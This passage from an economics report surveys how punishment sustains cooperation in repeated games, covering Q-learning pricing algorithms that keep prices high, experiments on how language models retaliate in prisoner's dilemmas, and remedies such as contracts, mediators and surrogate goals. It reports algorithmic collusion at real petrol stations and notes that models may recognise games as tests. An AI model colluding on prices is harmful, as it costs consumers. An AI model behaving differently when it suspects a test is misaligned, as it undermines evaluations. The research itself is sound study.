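Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its own price, much as it had in response to an undercut. A seller has little reason to deter its rival from charging more, but this response doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, because a penal code can punish any departure from the plan. In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 starting points. In those pairs, high prices would have returned after any disturbance, so we can't read their return as forgiveness.

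Their strongest evidence comes from calculating each seller's best possible plan against its partner's fixed strategy, including plans that keep deviating. The best plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one seller could gain in all but one pair. The sellers' threats were too weak to deter a rival that planned ahead, and high prices survived because neither seller tried such a plan. In five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. This is a demanding test, since a real seller wouldn't know its rival's whole table, and a rival that was still learning might adapt.

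In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove that high prices can arise without any threat. Suppose every cell starts at 0 and every sale brings some profit. If both sellers happen to charge the high price in every round of the experimental phase, the cell for that price rises above 0 while the cells for lower prices stay at 0. When the experiments end, each seller charges the price with the highest estimate forever, without having learned that undercutting would earn more. They show that this has a positive probability and calculate a lower bound for it. Sellers can also get stuck at the competitive price in the same way.

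Both papers connect this outcome to Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium. The sellers' error persists for the same reason A's and B's did when they overestimated how much mutual defection would hurt them. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that make sellers play grim trigger, a credible threat if the sellers are patient enough, so real punishment is possible in their model too.

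Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, show that learning need not destroy such threats. Q-learners will very probably keep to a subgame-perfect equilibrium if every deviation from it brings a definite loss and their Q-tables start close to those of the equilibrium. If the learners are patient, the payoffs of such equilibria can come close to almost any that the folk theorem allows. But a table that starts this close already has nearly correct estimates for every history the seller can remember, including the punishments. The paper's theorem doesn't cover how sellers that start without these estimates would acquire them.

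At least one algorithm did learn a simple punishment in simulated training. Its rule, described in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), rewards joint cooperation and punishes a deviation for one round. The paper argues that grim trigger would suit a pricing algorithm badly because competitors may experiment or make mistakes. Whether punishment sustains high prices seems to depend on the algorithm and how it was trained.

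Market data can't easily show whether prices are high because of a threat of punishment or because the pricing software never tried undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites evidence of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Those stations' prices may be high for either reason.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had trained with different partners, with learning switched off, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. The sellers evidently had no general threat to use against a new rival. Calvano and colleagues also swapped partners but let the sellers keep learning, and the sellers partly rebuilt their high prices over tens of thousands of rounds. A regulator could therefore disrupt high prices by changing who competes with whom, though perhaps only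 for a time.

### Asking language models what they would do

An experimenter can't read a language model's strategy from a table, but can describe a situation and ask the model for a move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did this for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. On the report's usual scale, this is the standing game with c = 0.5 instead of 1. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Like a forced deviation, this shows how the model would respond to outcomes that cooperation never produces.

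All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The next table shows how often they cooperated after the other outcomes. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the average number of rounds that two cooperating copies of a model would take to cooperate again after one of them defects once by mistake. It assumes that both copies then play the way the model did in its answers.

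| Model | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 100% | 100% | never |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0% | 2% | 42% | 10 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |
| **GPT-5** | 0% | 54% | 100% | 3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 26% | 98% | 56% | 4 |

Four of the models always retaliated, and Llama did so about three quarters of the time. GPT-4o played grim trigger, so a single defection would end cooperation for good. Two copies of Claude would take turns exploiting each other, because each defects after being exploited and cooperates after exploiting the other.

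A punishment can follow every defection and still be too weak to deter it. A partner who always defects against Claude's strategy alternates between 5 points and 1. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so the defector gains if there is any chance that the game will end. If that chance is 1% after each round, the defector expects 301 points instead of 300, and if it is 50%, 7.3 instead of 6. A partner who defects only once and then cooperates loses points when the game is likely to last. The Q-learning sellers also deterred a single deviation but not a longer plan.

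Pal and colleagues found that only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still Nash equilibria when the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round. When they told the models different stopping probabilities, up to 50%, Claude's strategy stayed the same. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less readily as the game became more likely to end, which is the direction theory predicts, but their strategies weren't equilibria either.

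In another experiment, Pal and colleagues varied the payoffs, which tests more directly whether a model fits its punishment to the stakes. Mutual cooperation paid 10, cooperating alone 0, defecting alone 10 + x and mutual defection x, so a higher x made defection more tempting and its punishment milder. Claude kept the same strategy for every x below 10. Against that strategy, a permanent defector alternates between 10 + x and x, averaging 5 + x, which exceeds the 10 from cooperation when x is above 5. At x = 8, the defector averages 13. Grim trigger would have deterred the defector if the chance of another round was at least 80%, so a sufficient punishment was available. The models received the true payoffs and answered only with a move, so the experiment shows that some of their punishments were too mild, but not whether a wrong estimate was the reason.

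The models' cooperation also doesn't always depend on the threat of punishment. Pal and colleagues had them play games of exactly ten rounds, announced in advance. Nobody can punish a defection in the tenth round, yet every model except GPT-5 cooperated to the end. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games. This fits cooperation based on the threat of retaliation, except that in theory such cooperation should unravel from the last round back to the first.

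### Betrayals and mistakes

Other experiments disturb the game after the models have started playing. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a market in which each of two firms chooses how much to produce. Under the game's profit formula, the firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75 units, and the Nash equilibrium is 5 units each. The experimenters raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable amount if the other firm stays at 3.75. The language model running the other firm raised its output to 5, and returned to 3.75 after the cheating firm had made amends by cutting its output to 2.5.

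The same formula suggests that the retaliation alone was slightly too mild to make cheating unprofitable. Cheating gains about 3.5 and a round at the Nash output costs about 3.1, so the cheat lost money mainly through its apology, which cost it at least 6. The paper attributes the model's response to lost trust and a dislike of inequality, but it infers both from the model's output figures, the only thing it measured, in what appears to be a single demonstration.

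Older models responded to defection in very different ways. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 especially forgiving towards opponents who defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated afterwards. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a player who knows the other makes mistakes might forgive a single defection.

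Random mistakes also favour more aggressive strategies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. He used three styles of prompt, turned the strategies into programs, and simulated small populations in which successful types spread until one took over. The three types started out equally common. Without mistakes, the aggressive type won 13% of runs, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, it won 29%. The aggressive type won more often in all twelve combinations, and the cooperative type won less often in eleven.

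False triggers are a likely cause, because cooperative strategies that retaliate will punish each other for flipped moves. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests this explanation for strategies like tit for tat. But the models wrote their strategies in advance, so we can't infer from the result how they would respond to a mistake during play.

### The same partner or a new one

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and instructed each model to maximise its own points.

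The prisoner's dilemma has the standing game's payoffs, each raised by 1. In the repeated version, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, so the discounted loss from permanent punishment was 4 and the gain from defecting was 1. The game therefore passes both the ordinary test and the test for strategic risk. The next table gives the average payoff over all four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. These figures are not rates of cooperation.

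| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.07 |
| **Repetition with the same partner** | 0.59 |
| **New partners each round, with their past moves shown** | 0.32 |
| **New partners, with their earlier partners' moves shown too** | 0.23 |
| **A mediator who can play for those who delegate** | 0.70 |
| **Contracts with payments between players** | 0.80 |

Repetition made a large difference, which suggests that the models responded to the prospect of future rounds. But the payoff fell by about half when partners changed, even though sufficiently patient players can in theory sustain full cooperation in that setting by punishing anyone with a bad record. The models did punish in that setting, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a player who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with a player who had just cooperated than with one who had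 no record yet. Punishment deters only to the extent that players treat cooperators better than defectors, and here the models failed to reward the cooperators.

The payoff fell further with the longer record, even though that record lets a player distinguish someone who exploited a partner from someone who punished a defector. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) likewise reports that longer recall erodes cooperation among language models. The discount factor in its prisoner's dilemma is 0.99 and the critical value is 0.5, so a lack of slack can't explain the erosion.

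Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever of the six models earned the most. With repeated play, this raised the average payoff to 0.99. The result is encouraging, but the simulation included only existing models, none of them trained to find weak points in the others' punishments. An agent trained to do so might find plans like those that would have earned the Q-learning sellers 17.5% more.

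The models' written reasons were mostly about their own payoffs and equilibrium play, and when the game was repeated, they often included influencing the other player. Another language model classified these reasons, which were written before each choice and may not be what caused it. The analysis didn't cover whether the models had correctly worked out how much a punishment would lower payoffs.

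### What further games could show

None of these experiments gives an agent a wrong figure for the payoff from mutual defection, or compares an agent's own estimate of that payoff with the true value. They show that some agents punish too mildly and that many respond badly to mistakes. The claim that errors about the punishment would make such agents defect, as they made A defect, is still an inference from the theory.

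Running more prisoner's dilemmas may not settle the question. The game is so well known that it probably appears in the models' training data, and they may recognise it as a test. Small changes in wording can also affect their choices more than the payoffs do. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always, although the payoffs were the same. A model that cooperates because it hasn't found a profitable deviation may also stop cooperating once it becomes better at planning.

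Researchers could instead study the separate abilities and tendencies that make an agent cooperate, such as how it weighs future payoffs, how well it predicts others' responses and how easily others can exploit it. They would use many different tasks to test whether an agent has each property, and separately test how that property affects what happens when agents meet. For unused punishments, one task could give a model a market's history and ask what a price war would cost each firm. A separate experiment could give agents estimates that are wrong by known amounts and count how often they defect. In the standing game at δ = 0.6, agents that follow the theory should start to defect when they believe the payoff from mutual defection is more than 1/3. Researchers might still pick the wrong properties or define them badly, so they would also need to watch whole games to check their predictions.

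## Designing punishments that survive error

A designer who expects mistakes can change the punishment or try to do without it. The remedies below suit different mistakes, and each still depends on an estimate.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan for every payoff table that might arise** | Payoffs change unpredictably | Players must be more patient | Possibilities missing from the list |
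| **Leave details of the punishment open** | Payoffs differ slightly from the estimates | Players can't foresee the punishment exactly | Whether the open part hurts enough |
| **Punish later or for less time** | Accidental defections | Weaker deterrence | Errors about the punishment payoff |
| **Use a contract, a mediator or one shared agent** | Retaliation is unreliable | Someone must enforce or run the arrangement | Mistakes by whoever does |
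| **Replace the punishment with a cheaper substitute** | Carrying out a threat does great harm | Each side must be able to check the other's agent | Owners who gain by cheating |

### When nobody knows which payoffs come next

In *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments*, Carroll (2021) studies players who know which payoff tables might come up but not when. They see the current table before each move but have no probabilities for later ones. He looks for an ex post perfect equilibrium, meaning strategies that are subgame-perfect for every possible sequence of tables. Players then don't need to forecast later tables, because no player could gain by deviating, whatever the sequence.

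In his main example, a firm sells to a new buyer each round. The buyer can see the firm's past behavior but not the quality of today's product. An expensive product costs 6 and a cheap one is free. Discerning buyers pay 6 only if they expect high quality, while undiscerning buyers value the expensive product whatever its quality. The firm can also sabotage its own products, which costs it money and makes them worthless to everyone. It would do this only as punishment for cheating earlier, much as A and B used harm in the stick and carrot.

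There are two possible markets, which differ in the cost of quality, the cost of sabotage and the share of undiscerning buyers. The table gives the firm's payoffs when buyers correctly anticipate what it will do.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality, everyone buys** | 4 | 5 |
| **Low quality, only undiscerning buyers buy** | 3 | 4 |
| **Sabotage, nobody buys** | −2 | −3 |
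| **Gain from secretly cutting quality** | 2 | 1 |
| **Gain from skipping the sabotage** | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the first market comes up every round. If the firm cheats, it must sabotage its products for one round before returning to high quality, and if it skips the sabotage, the punishment restarts. Cheating or skipping gains it 2 now and loses it 6 next round (−2 instead of 4), so the plan works if 6δ is at least 2, or δ ≥ 1/3. In the second market, the firm is most tempted to skip the sabotage, which gains it 3 now and loses it 8 next round, so δ must be at least 3/8. Carroll shows that no other punishment works at a lower δ in either market.

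Now suppose either market can come up in any round. At δ = 0.4, the firm would be patient enough for high quality in each market on its own, but cooperation fails when it might face both:

1. The second market comes up when the firm is due to sabotage its products. Skipping gains it 3.
2. The firm may expect the first market in every later round. The most it can lose there is 4 a round, because it never earns more than 4 and can always get 0 by making low-quality products. At δ = 0.4 that loss is worth 4 × 0.4/0.6 = 2.67 today, less than 3, so the firm skips the sabotage.
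3. Buyers therefore can't count on sabotage in the second market. If only that market lies ahead, the worst credible punishment is a return to low quality, which costs the firm 1 a round, or 0.67 today. Cutting quality gains it at least 1, so buyers stop trusting it in both markets.

The firm needs a δ of at least 3/7 for the loss in the second step to reach 3. At 3/7, the simple stick-and-carrot plan still isn't severe enough. If the sabotage is due in the second market and the first market follows, a firm that skips the sabotage gains 3 and loses 6 in the next round, so the simple plan requires a δ of at least 1/2.

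For δ between 3/7 and 1/2, Carroll's solution is a public lottery that decides when the punishment ends. Suppose δ = 0.45 and the first market comes up in every later round. High quality for ever is then worth 4/0.55 = 7.27. If sabotage in the first market always led back to high quality, the punishment would be milder than necessary, since the firm would accept it for a smaller chance of returning. The lottery therefore ends the punishment with a probability of only 61% after a round of sabotage there, and 92% after a round in the second market. These probabilities leave the firm just willing to go through with the punishment. A punishment that is about to start is then worth 0, so the firm stands to lose 7.27 next round instead of 6. That loss is worth 3.27 today, which outweighs the gain of 3 from skipping. Carroll's full version adjusts the lottery further, so that the difference between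 reward and punishment stays the same whichever markets follow.

This precision also means that a firm slightly less patient than the designer thinks would refuse the sabotage. At δ = 0.45 the designer could give the firm a margin by ending the punishment a little sooner, but when δ is close to 3/7 there is no room to do so.

To plan for every possible payoff table, A and B must assume the mildest punishment they might face. Suppose the payoff from mutual defection, p, may be 0 or 0.4 in any round, and they see which before they move. If they shared a reliable forecast that p would average 0.2 in every future round, grim trigger could sustain cooperation from δ = 0.56. Without a forecast, they need a δ of at least 0.625, the threshold when p is 0.4 in every round. This higher threshold protects them from wrong forecasts, but not from a p of 0.6 that neither of them had considered.

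Carroll's full results don't apply to A and B, because he allows only one player who cares about the future. Each of his buyers cares only about getting a good deal today, so the plan has to motivate only the firm. When several players care about the future, a single punishment that is worst for a deviator in every sequence may not exist. His results also depend on the public lottery. In ordinary repeated games, economists can usually drop either assumption.

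*Uncertain repeated games* (Krasikov and Lamba, 2023) extends the idea to several long-run players. It shows that if the players are patient enough and each payoff table leaves room to reward and punish them separately, not knowing the future barely lowers their payoffs. The paper's plan keeps a running total of each player's temptations to deviate and changes what that player must do if the total exceeds a cap. Runs of tables that push the total over the cap are rare, so the changes barely affect average payoffs.

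That result holds only as δ approaches 1, so it wouldn't help A and B, whose δ is 0.6. Krasikov and Lamba give a complete answer for every discount factor when the game is symmetric and the players always act alike, including during punishments. Two identical petrol stations that raise and lower their prices together would qualify.

### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

Players may also find that the current payoffs differ slightly from those the designer used. A penal code is complete if it prescribes what every player should do after every history. *The Robustness of Incomplete Penal Codes in Repeated Interactions* (Gossner, 2020) shows that complete codes have only limited robustness to small changes in the payoffs. Gossner proposes incomplete codes, which prescribe only part of the players' behaviour, and proves a folk theorem for robust codes of this kind.

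A punishment can survive error better if it specifies less. Suppose the two petrol stations agree that after a breach both will charge 1.47 for ever, because the designer calculated this as the competitive price. If one owner's costs are a little lower than the designer thought, he earns slightly more by charging 1.46. He is already in the price war, and no harsher punishment is left to deter him, so he departs from the code. The code is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the designer was out by only a penny. An incomplete code could instead leave the owners free to compete after a breach, so that each finds his own best price whatever his costs are.

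Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem. Each player has only two actions, and defecting against a defector gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, so a small error doesn't change which action is better. The problem arises when players have many similar options or when a punishment has to leave someone indifferent.

Gossner, in *The Robustness of Incomplete Codes of Law*, compares the designer to a lawmaker who knows people's preferences imperfectly. He finds that some incomplete codes can be robust even when no complete code is. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, explain that players may fill the gaps in Gossner's codes differently depending on the exact game.

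The designer still has to judge what will happen where the punishment is left unspecified. In the petrol example, he must know that free competition would cost a deviator more than he gained, though he doesn't need to know the exact competitive price. If p might be 0.4 instead of 0, leaving the price open won't make the threat sufficient. The owners must also have roughly the same expectations about what is left unspecified, or one of them may underestimate what a breach would cost him.

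Cavounidis and colleagues deal with errors about patience. They ask which strategies remain optimal at every discount factor δ above some level, so that players need only know that they are patient enough. Grim trigger is one such strategy in the standing game, because it remains optimal at every δ from 1/2 upwards. When all players see each other's actions, they can still reach a wide range of payoffs with such strategies.

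The test mainly rules out punishments in which the punisher chooses between actions at random. He will do this only if he is indifferent between them. If one action gives him a lower payoff now, his later payoff must be higher by exactly enough to make up the difference, and that amount depends on δ. This matters most when players can't see each other's moves, because many theories of cooperation under those conditions rely on exact indifference. If each player sees only a private signal of what the other did, and these signals are independent once the actions are fixed, permanent defection is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that passes the test.

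### Leniency and forgiveness

After an accidental defection, the players lose more from a harsh response than from a mild one. A lenient player waits for more than one defection before punishing, while a forgiving player punishes but then returns to cooperation. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) describes a lenient version of grim trigger for large populations, in which a player's record is good while it shows fewer than K defections, and two players who meet cooperate only if both have good records.

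The table compares the two approaches in the standing game at δ = 0.9, assuming that a player who means to cooperate defects by accident in 5% of rounds. Both players see the defection, but the other player can't tell whether it was deliberate. If they never punished and never defected deliberately, each would get 9.5 in total. The last column shows how high p could be before a deliberate defection becomes profitable.

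| Response to rounds with a defection | Total for each honest player | Does it deter? | Highest p at which it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever after the first | 5.06 | Yes | 0.72 |
| Defect for ever after the second | 7.42 | Yes | 0.47 |
| Defect for ever after the third | 8.53 | No | below 0 |
| Defect for one round after each | 8.73 | No | below 0 |
| Defect for two rounds after each | 8.14 | Yes | 0.22 |
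| Defect for three rounds after each | 7.67 | Yes | 0.41 |

Under grim trigger, honest players lose almost half of what they could have had. Punishing each defection for only two rounds recovers most of that loss, but it fails if p is above 0.22, while grim trigger works up to 0.72. The shorter punishment therefore suits a designer who worries mainly about accidents, and a longer one suits a designer who worries mainly about having misjudged p. Punishing for three rounds instead of two raises the limit on p from 0.22 to 0.41 but lowers each player's total by about 0.5.

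The usual objection to leniency is that it invites exploitation. If A knows that B will overlook the first two defections, he can defect twice without being punished. In the row with three defections, a deliberate defection gains A 0.95 on average (slightly less than 1, because accidents happen anyway), while using up one of the three chances lowers his later payoffs by only 0.90. He therefore defects in the first round, and so does B, since the chance is lost whatever B does. They then cooperate with two chances left, but each gets 6.68 in total, less than the 7.42 each would have got if they had agreed on two chances from the start.

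Leniency doesn't always fail this way, though. With two chances, A loses 1.92 by using up the first, so he saves it for an accident. A player saves his next chance if he values it more than what he could gain by wasting it. More patient players value it more, and at δ = 0.95 even the third chance is worth keeping. The designer can work this out in advance if he knows δ, the accident rate and p.

Tit for tat, the best-known forgiving strategy, succeeded in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. A player using it forgives a partner who cooperates again, but two players using it can't easily recover from an accidental defection. If A defects by mistake, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A retaliates while B cooperates, and they keep alternating. At δ = 0.6, this alternation is worth 2.19 to B from the moment he first retaliates, whereas overlooking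 the mistake would be worth 2.5, so his threat to retaliate isn't credible.

A variant called perfect tit for tat restores cooperation faster after a mistake. Each player cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After A's mistake, both defect once and then both cooperate. But in the standing game, a deviator loses slightly less from a single round of mutual defection than the 1 he gained, however patient he is.

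Lerer and Peysakhovich's forgiving agents also did far better in Coins than their grim-trigger agents, though forgiveness wasn't the only difference. The designer can reduce the harm to honest players in other ways too. Capitaine and colleagues require statistical evidence before anyone punishes, and the selective punishment that Chassang and Takahashi describe compensates the player who was wronged.

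### Doing without retaliation

Punishments that players impose on each other can fail abruptly, however well the designer tunes them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn that often only a small difference in conditions separates total cooperation from total defection. They describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that people who weren't involved can punish it too. As conditions change gradually, the largest group that can sustain cooperation shrinks suddenly from everyone to no one.

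A contract replaces retaliation with a payment. Tewolde and colleagues define one as a set of transfers between the players that depend on their actions, and their language models got their highest payoffs with contracts. Suppose that in every round of the standing game, a player who defects alone has to pay the other 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0.5 instead of 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0.5 instead of −1. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, even in a single round, so cooperation no longer depends on the players caring about the future.

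The designer can also err on the side of setting the payment too high. A payment of 5 would deter a player who expects a court to enforce it only a quarter of the time. If A misjudges the situation and defects anyway, his defection loses the pair 1 in that round, and the payment only moves money from A to B. Under grim trigger at δ = 0.6, a similar mistake lost them 4.

But a contract needs someone who can establish what happened and make the loser pay. If B can accuse A at no cost and the court sometimes believes false accusations, a payment of 5 gives B a reason to accuse A every round. Owing 5 also won't deter a player who can't pay it. The designer still has to estimate the temptation to defect, the court's error rate and what each player can afford, but no longer has to know how much the players would lose from a permanent breakdown.

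A mediator makes the players' moves for them. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, each player can delegate his decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the standing game, the plan could be:

- If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both.
- If only one delegates, the mediator defects for him.

If both players delegate, each gets 1. A player who refuses and defects gets 0 rather than the 2 that made defecting attractive, because the mediator defects against him in the same round. A player who delegates also never gets less than he would have by defecting himself, so he doesn't have to worry about what the other player will do.

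Errors about p therefore matter far less. Under grim trigger at δ = 0.6, A cooperates only if he thinks p is at most 1/3. With a mediator, he delegates as long as he thinks p is below 1, meaning that mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation. He doesn't need to know the temptation or the discount factor. The mediator does need to know which combination of actions both players prefer to mutual defection, and the players have to trust it to follow the plan. If they disagree about which cooperative outcome is fair, they have to settle that before either delegates.

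AI agents might get a similar effect by reading each other's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe programs that read each other's source code before choosing a move. The simplest one cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, the two copies cooperate, and neither owner gains by submitting something else. But it would also punish a program that differs in one harmless line, just as the grim-trigger agents treated a different route to a coin as a defection.

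Another program avoids this problem. It cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. In the standing game, an owner who submitted a program that always defects would get 0.02 on average, compared with 1 if he submitted the same program as his opponent. The two programs can be written differently and still cooperate, as long as each can simulate the other accurately. As with the mediator, the response comes before the defector gains from defecting.

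The owners could also replace both agents with a single agent that maximises a welfare function they agree on, such as the two stations' total profit. That agent would have no opponent, so it wouldn't need to detect or punish defections. It may also be simpler to build than two agents that have to learn to deter each other.

This moves the difficulty to the agreement, because the agent needs both owners' payoffs and an owner may gain by misreporting his. In Stastny and colleagues' simple game, one option is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while a second is worth 2 to each. An agent that maximises the total chooses the first. If the disadvantaged player falsely claims that the first option would leave him with less than 0, the agent switches to the second, which gains him 1 and loses the other player 2.

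The payoff from mutual defection also affects how two owners divide their gains when they share an agent, because each will first ask what he would get without a deal. Suppose A and B can divide their joint total of 2 a round however they like, and agree that each should get what he would earn without a deal plus half of the remaining gain. If both would earn 0, each gets 1. If A convinces B that he would earn 0.4 on his own, A gets 1.2 and B gets 0.8. An error of 0.4 in that payoff now moves 0.2 a round from B to A, whereas under grim trigger it ended cooperation. The agreement holds only if neither owner can take back control, since otherwise they would again need a threat to stop him from doing so.

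### Making an executed threat less harmful

If the players can't avoid relying on threats, they can try to reduce the damage a threat does when someone carries it out. One way is to use a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that an owner gives his agent so that others will threaten it instead of what he really values. For example, an owner could build an agent that minds losing a worthless token exactly as much as losing a delivery lorry. Someone who wants to pressure the agent can then threaten the token, and if he carries out the threat, the owner still has his lorry.

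In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version called a safe Pareto improvement. Several owners delegate a game to their agents and change the agents' instructions together. The change is safe if it leaves every owner at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. The owners therefore don't have to estimate how likely a conflict is or agree on who would win it.

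Suppose software sets the prices at both petrol stations, with the standing payoffs and δ = 0.6. After a breach, the two programs would normally start a permanent price war that gives each owner 0 a round. The owners agree on a substitute: both stations keep the high price but close for an hour a day, which gives each owner 0.8 a round. They instruct the programs to treat the closures exactly as they would a price war.

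If neither program defects, the substitute changes nothing. But if A's program overestimates the payoff from a price war as 0.4, it makes the same error about the substitute, so it defects as it would have before.

| | Price war | Closures |
|---|---|---|
| **A's owner gets** | 2 | 3.2 |
| **B's owner gets** | −1 | 0.2 |
| **Pair loses, compared with cooperation** | 4 | 1.6 |

Both owners are better off than they would have been in a price war, although the program's estimate is as wrong as before.

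The most serious objection is that A's owner would like his program to defect, because the table shows that he gets 3.2 after the breach and would have got only 2.5 from cooperation. The threat deters the program only because the program counts the closures as worth 0. If A's owner secretly removes that instruction, the program will defect and leave B with 0.2. To deter A's owner himself, the closures would have to leave him with at most 1/3 a round, the same limit as for the price war. Each owner therefore has to be able to check the other's program. A possible reply is to make the instructions conditional, so that B's program starts a real price war unless it can verify that A's program counts the closures as worth 0. That restores the old threat against an owner who cheats, but the check itself could go wrong.

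The programs also have to treat the substitute exactly like the original, which may be hard to achieve with agents that learn their goals in training. If A's program gives the closures even slightly less weight than a price war, it has less reason to cooperate, and the owners could see more breaches than before. If it gives them more weight, B's program might threaten closures in situations where it would otherwise have made no threat.

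Making conflict less damaging could also make the owners less careful. An owner who expects a price war to ruin him has a strong reason to choose a cautious program and test its estimates. If a breakdown means only an hour's closure a day, he may prefer a more aggressive program and accept more breakdowns. The improvement is safe only compared with what the same programs would have done without it, so it may not be safe if it leads owners to choose different programs.

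Owners who can inspect each other's programs and bind themselves to joint instructions can sometimes simply agree to cooperate, and a contract or a mediator would then serve them better than the substitute. The substitute is more useful when they can't agree on what cooperation requires, as in the coin game where one player thought it meant the highest total and the other thought it meant an equal split. Those players could still agree that an hour's closure is better than a price war. But they might disagree about which substitute to use if one of them loses more from closing than the other.
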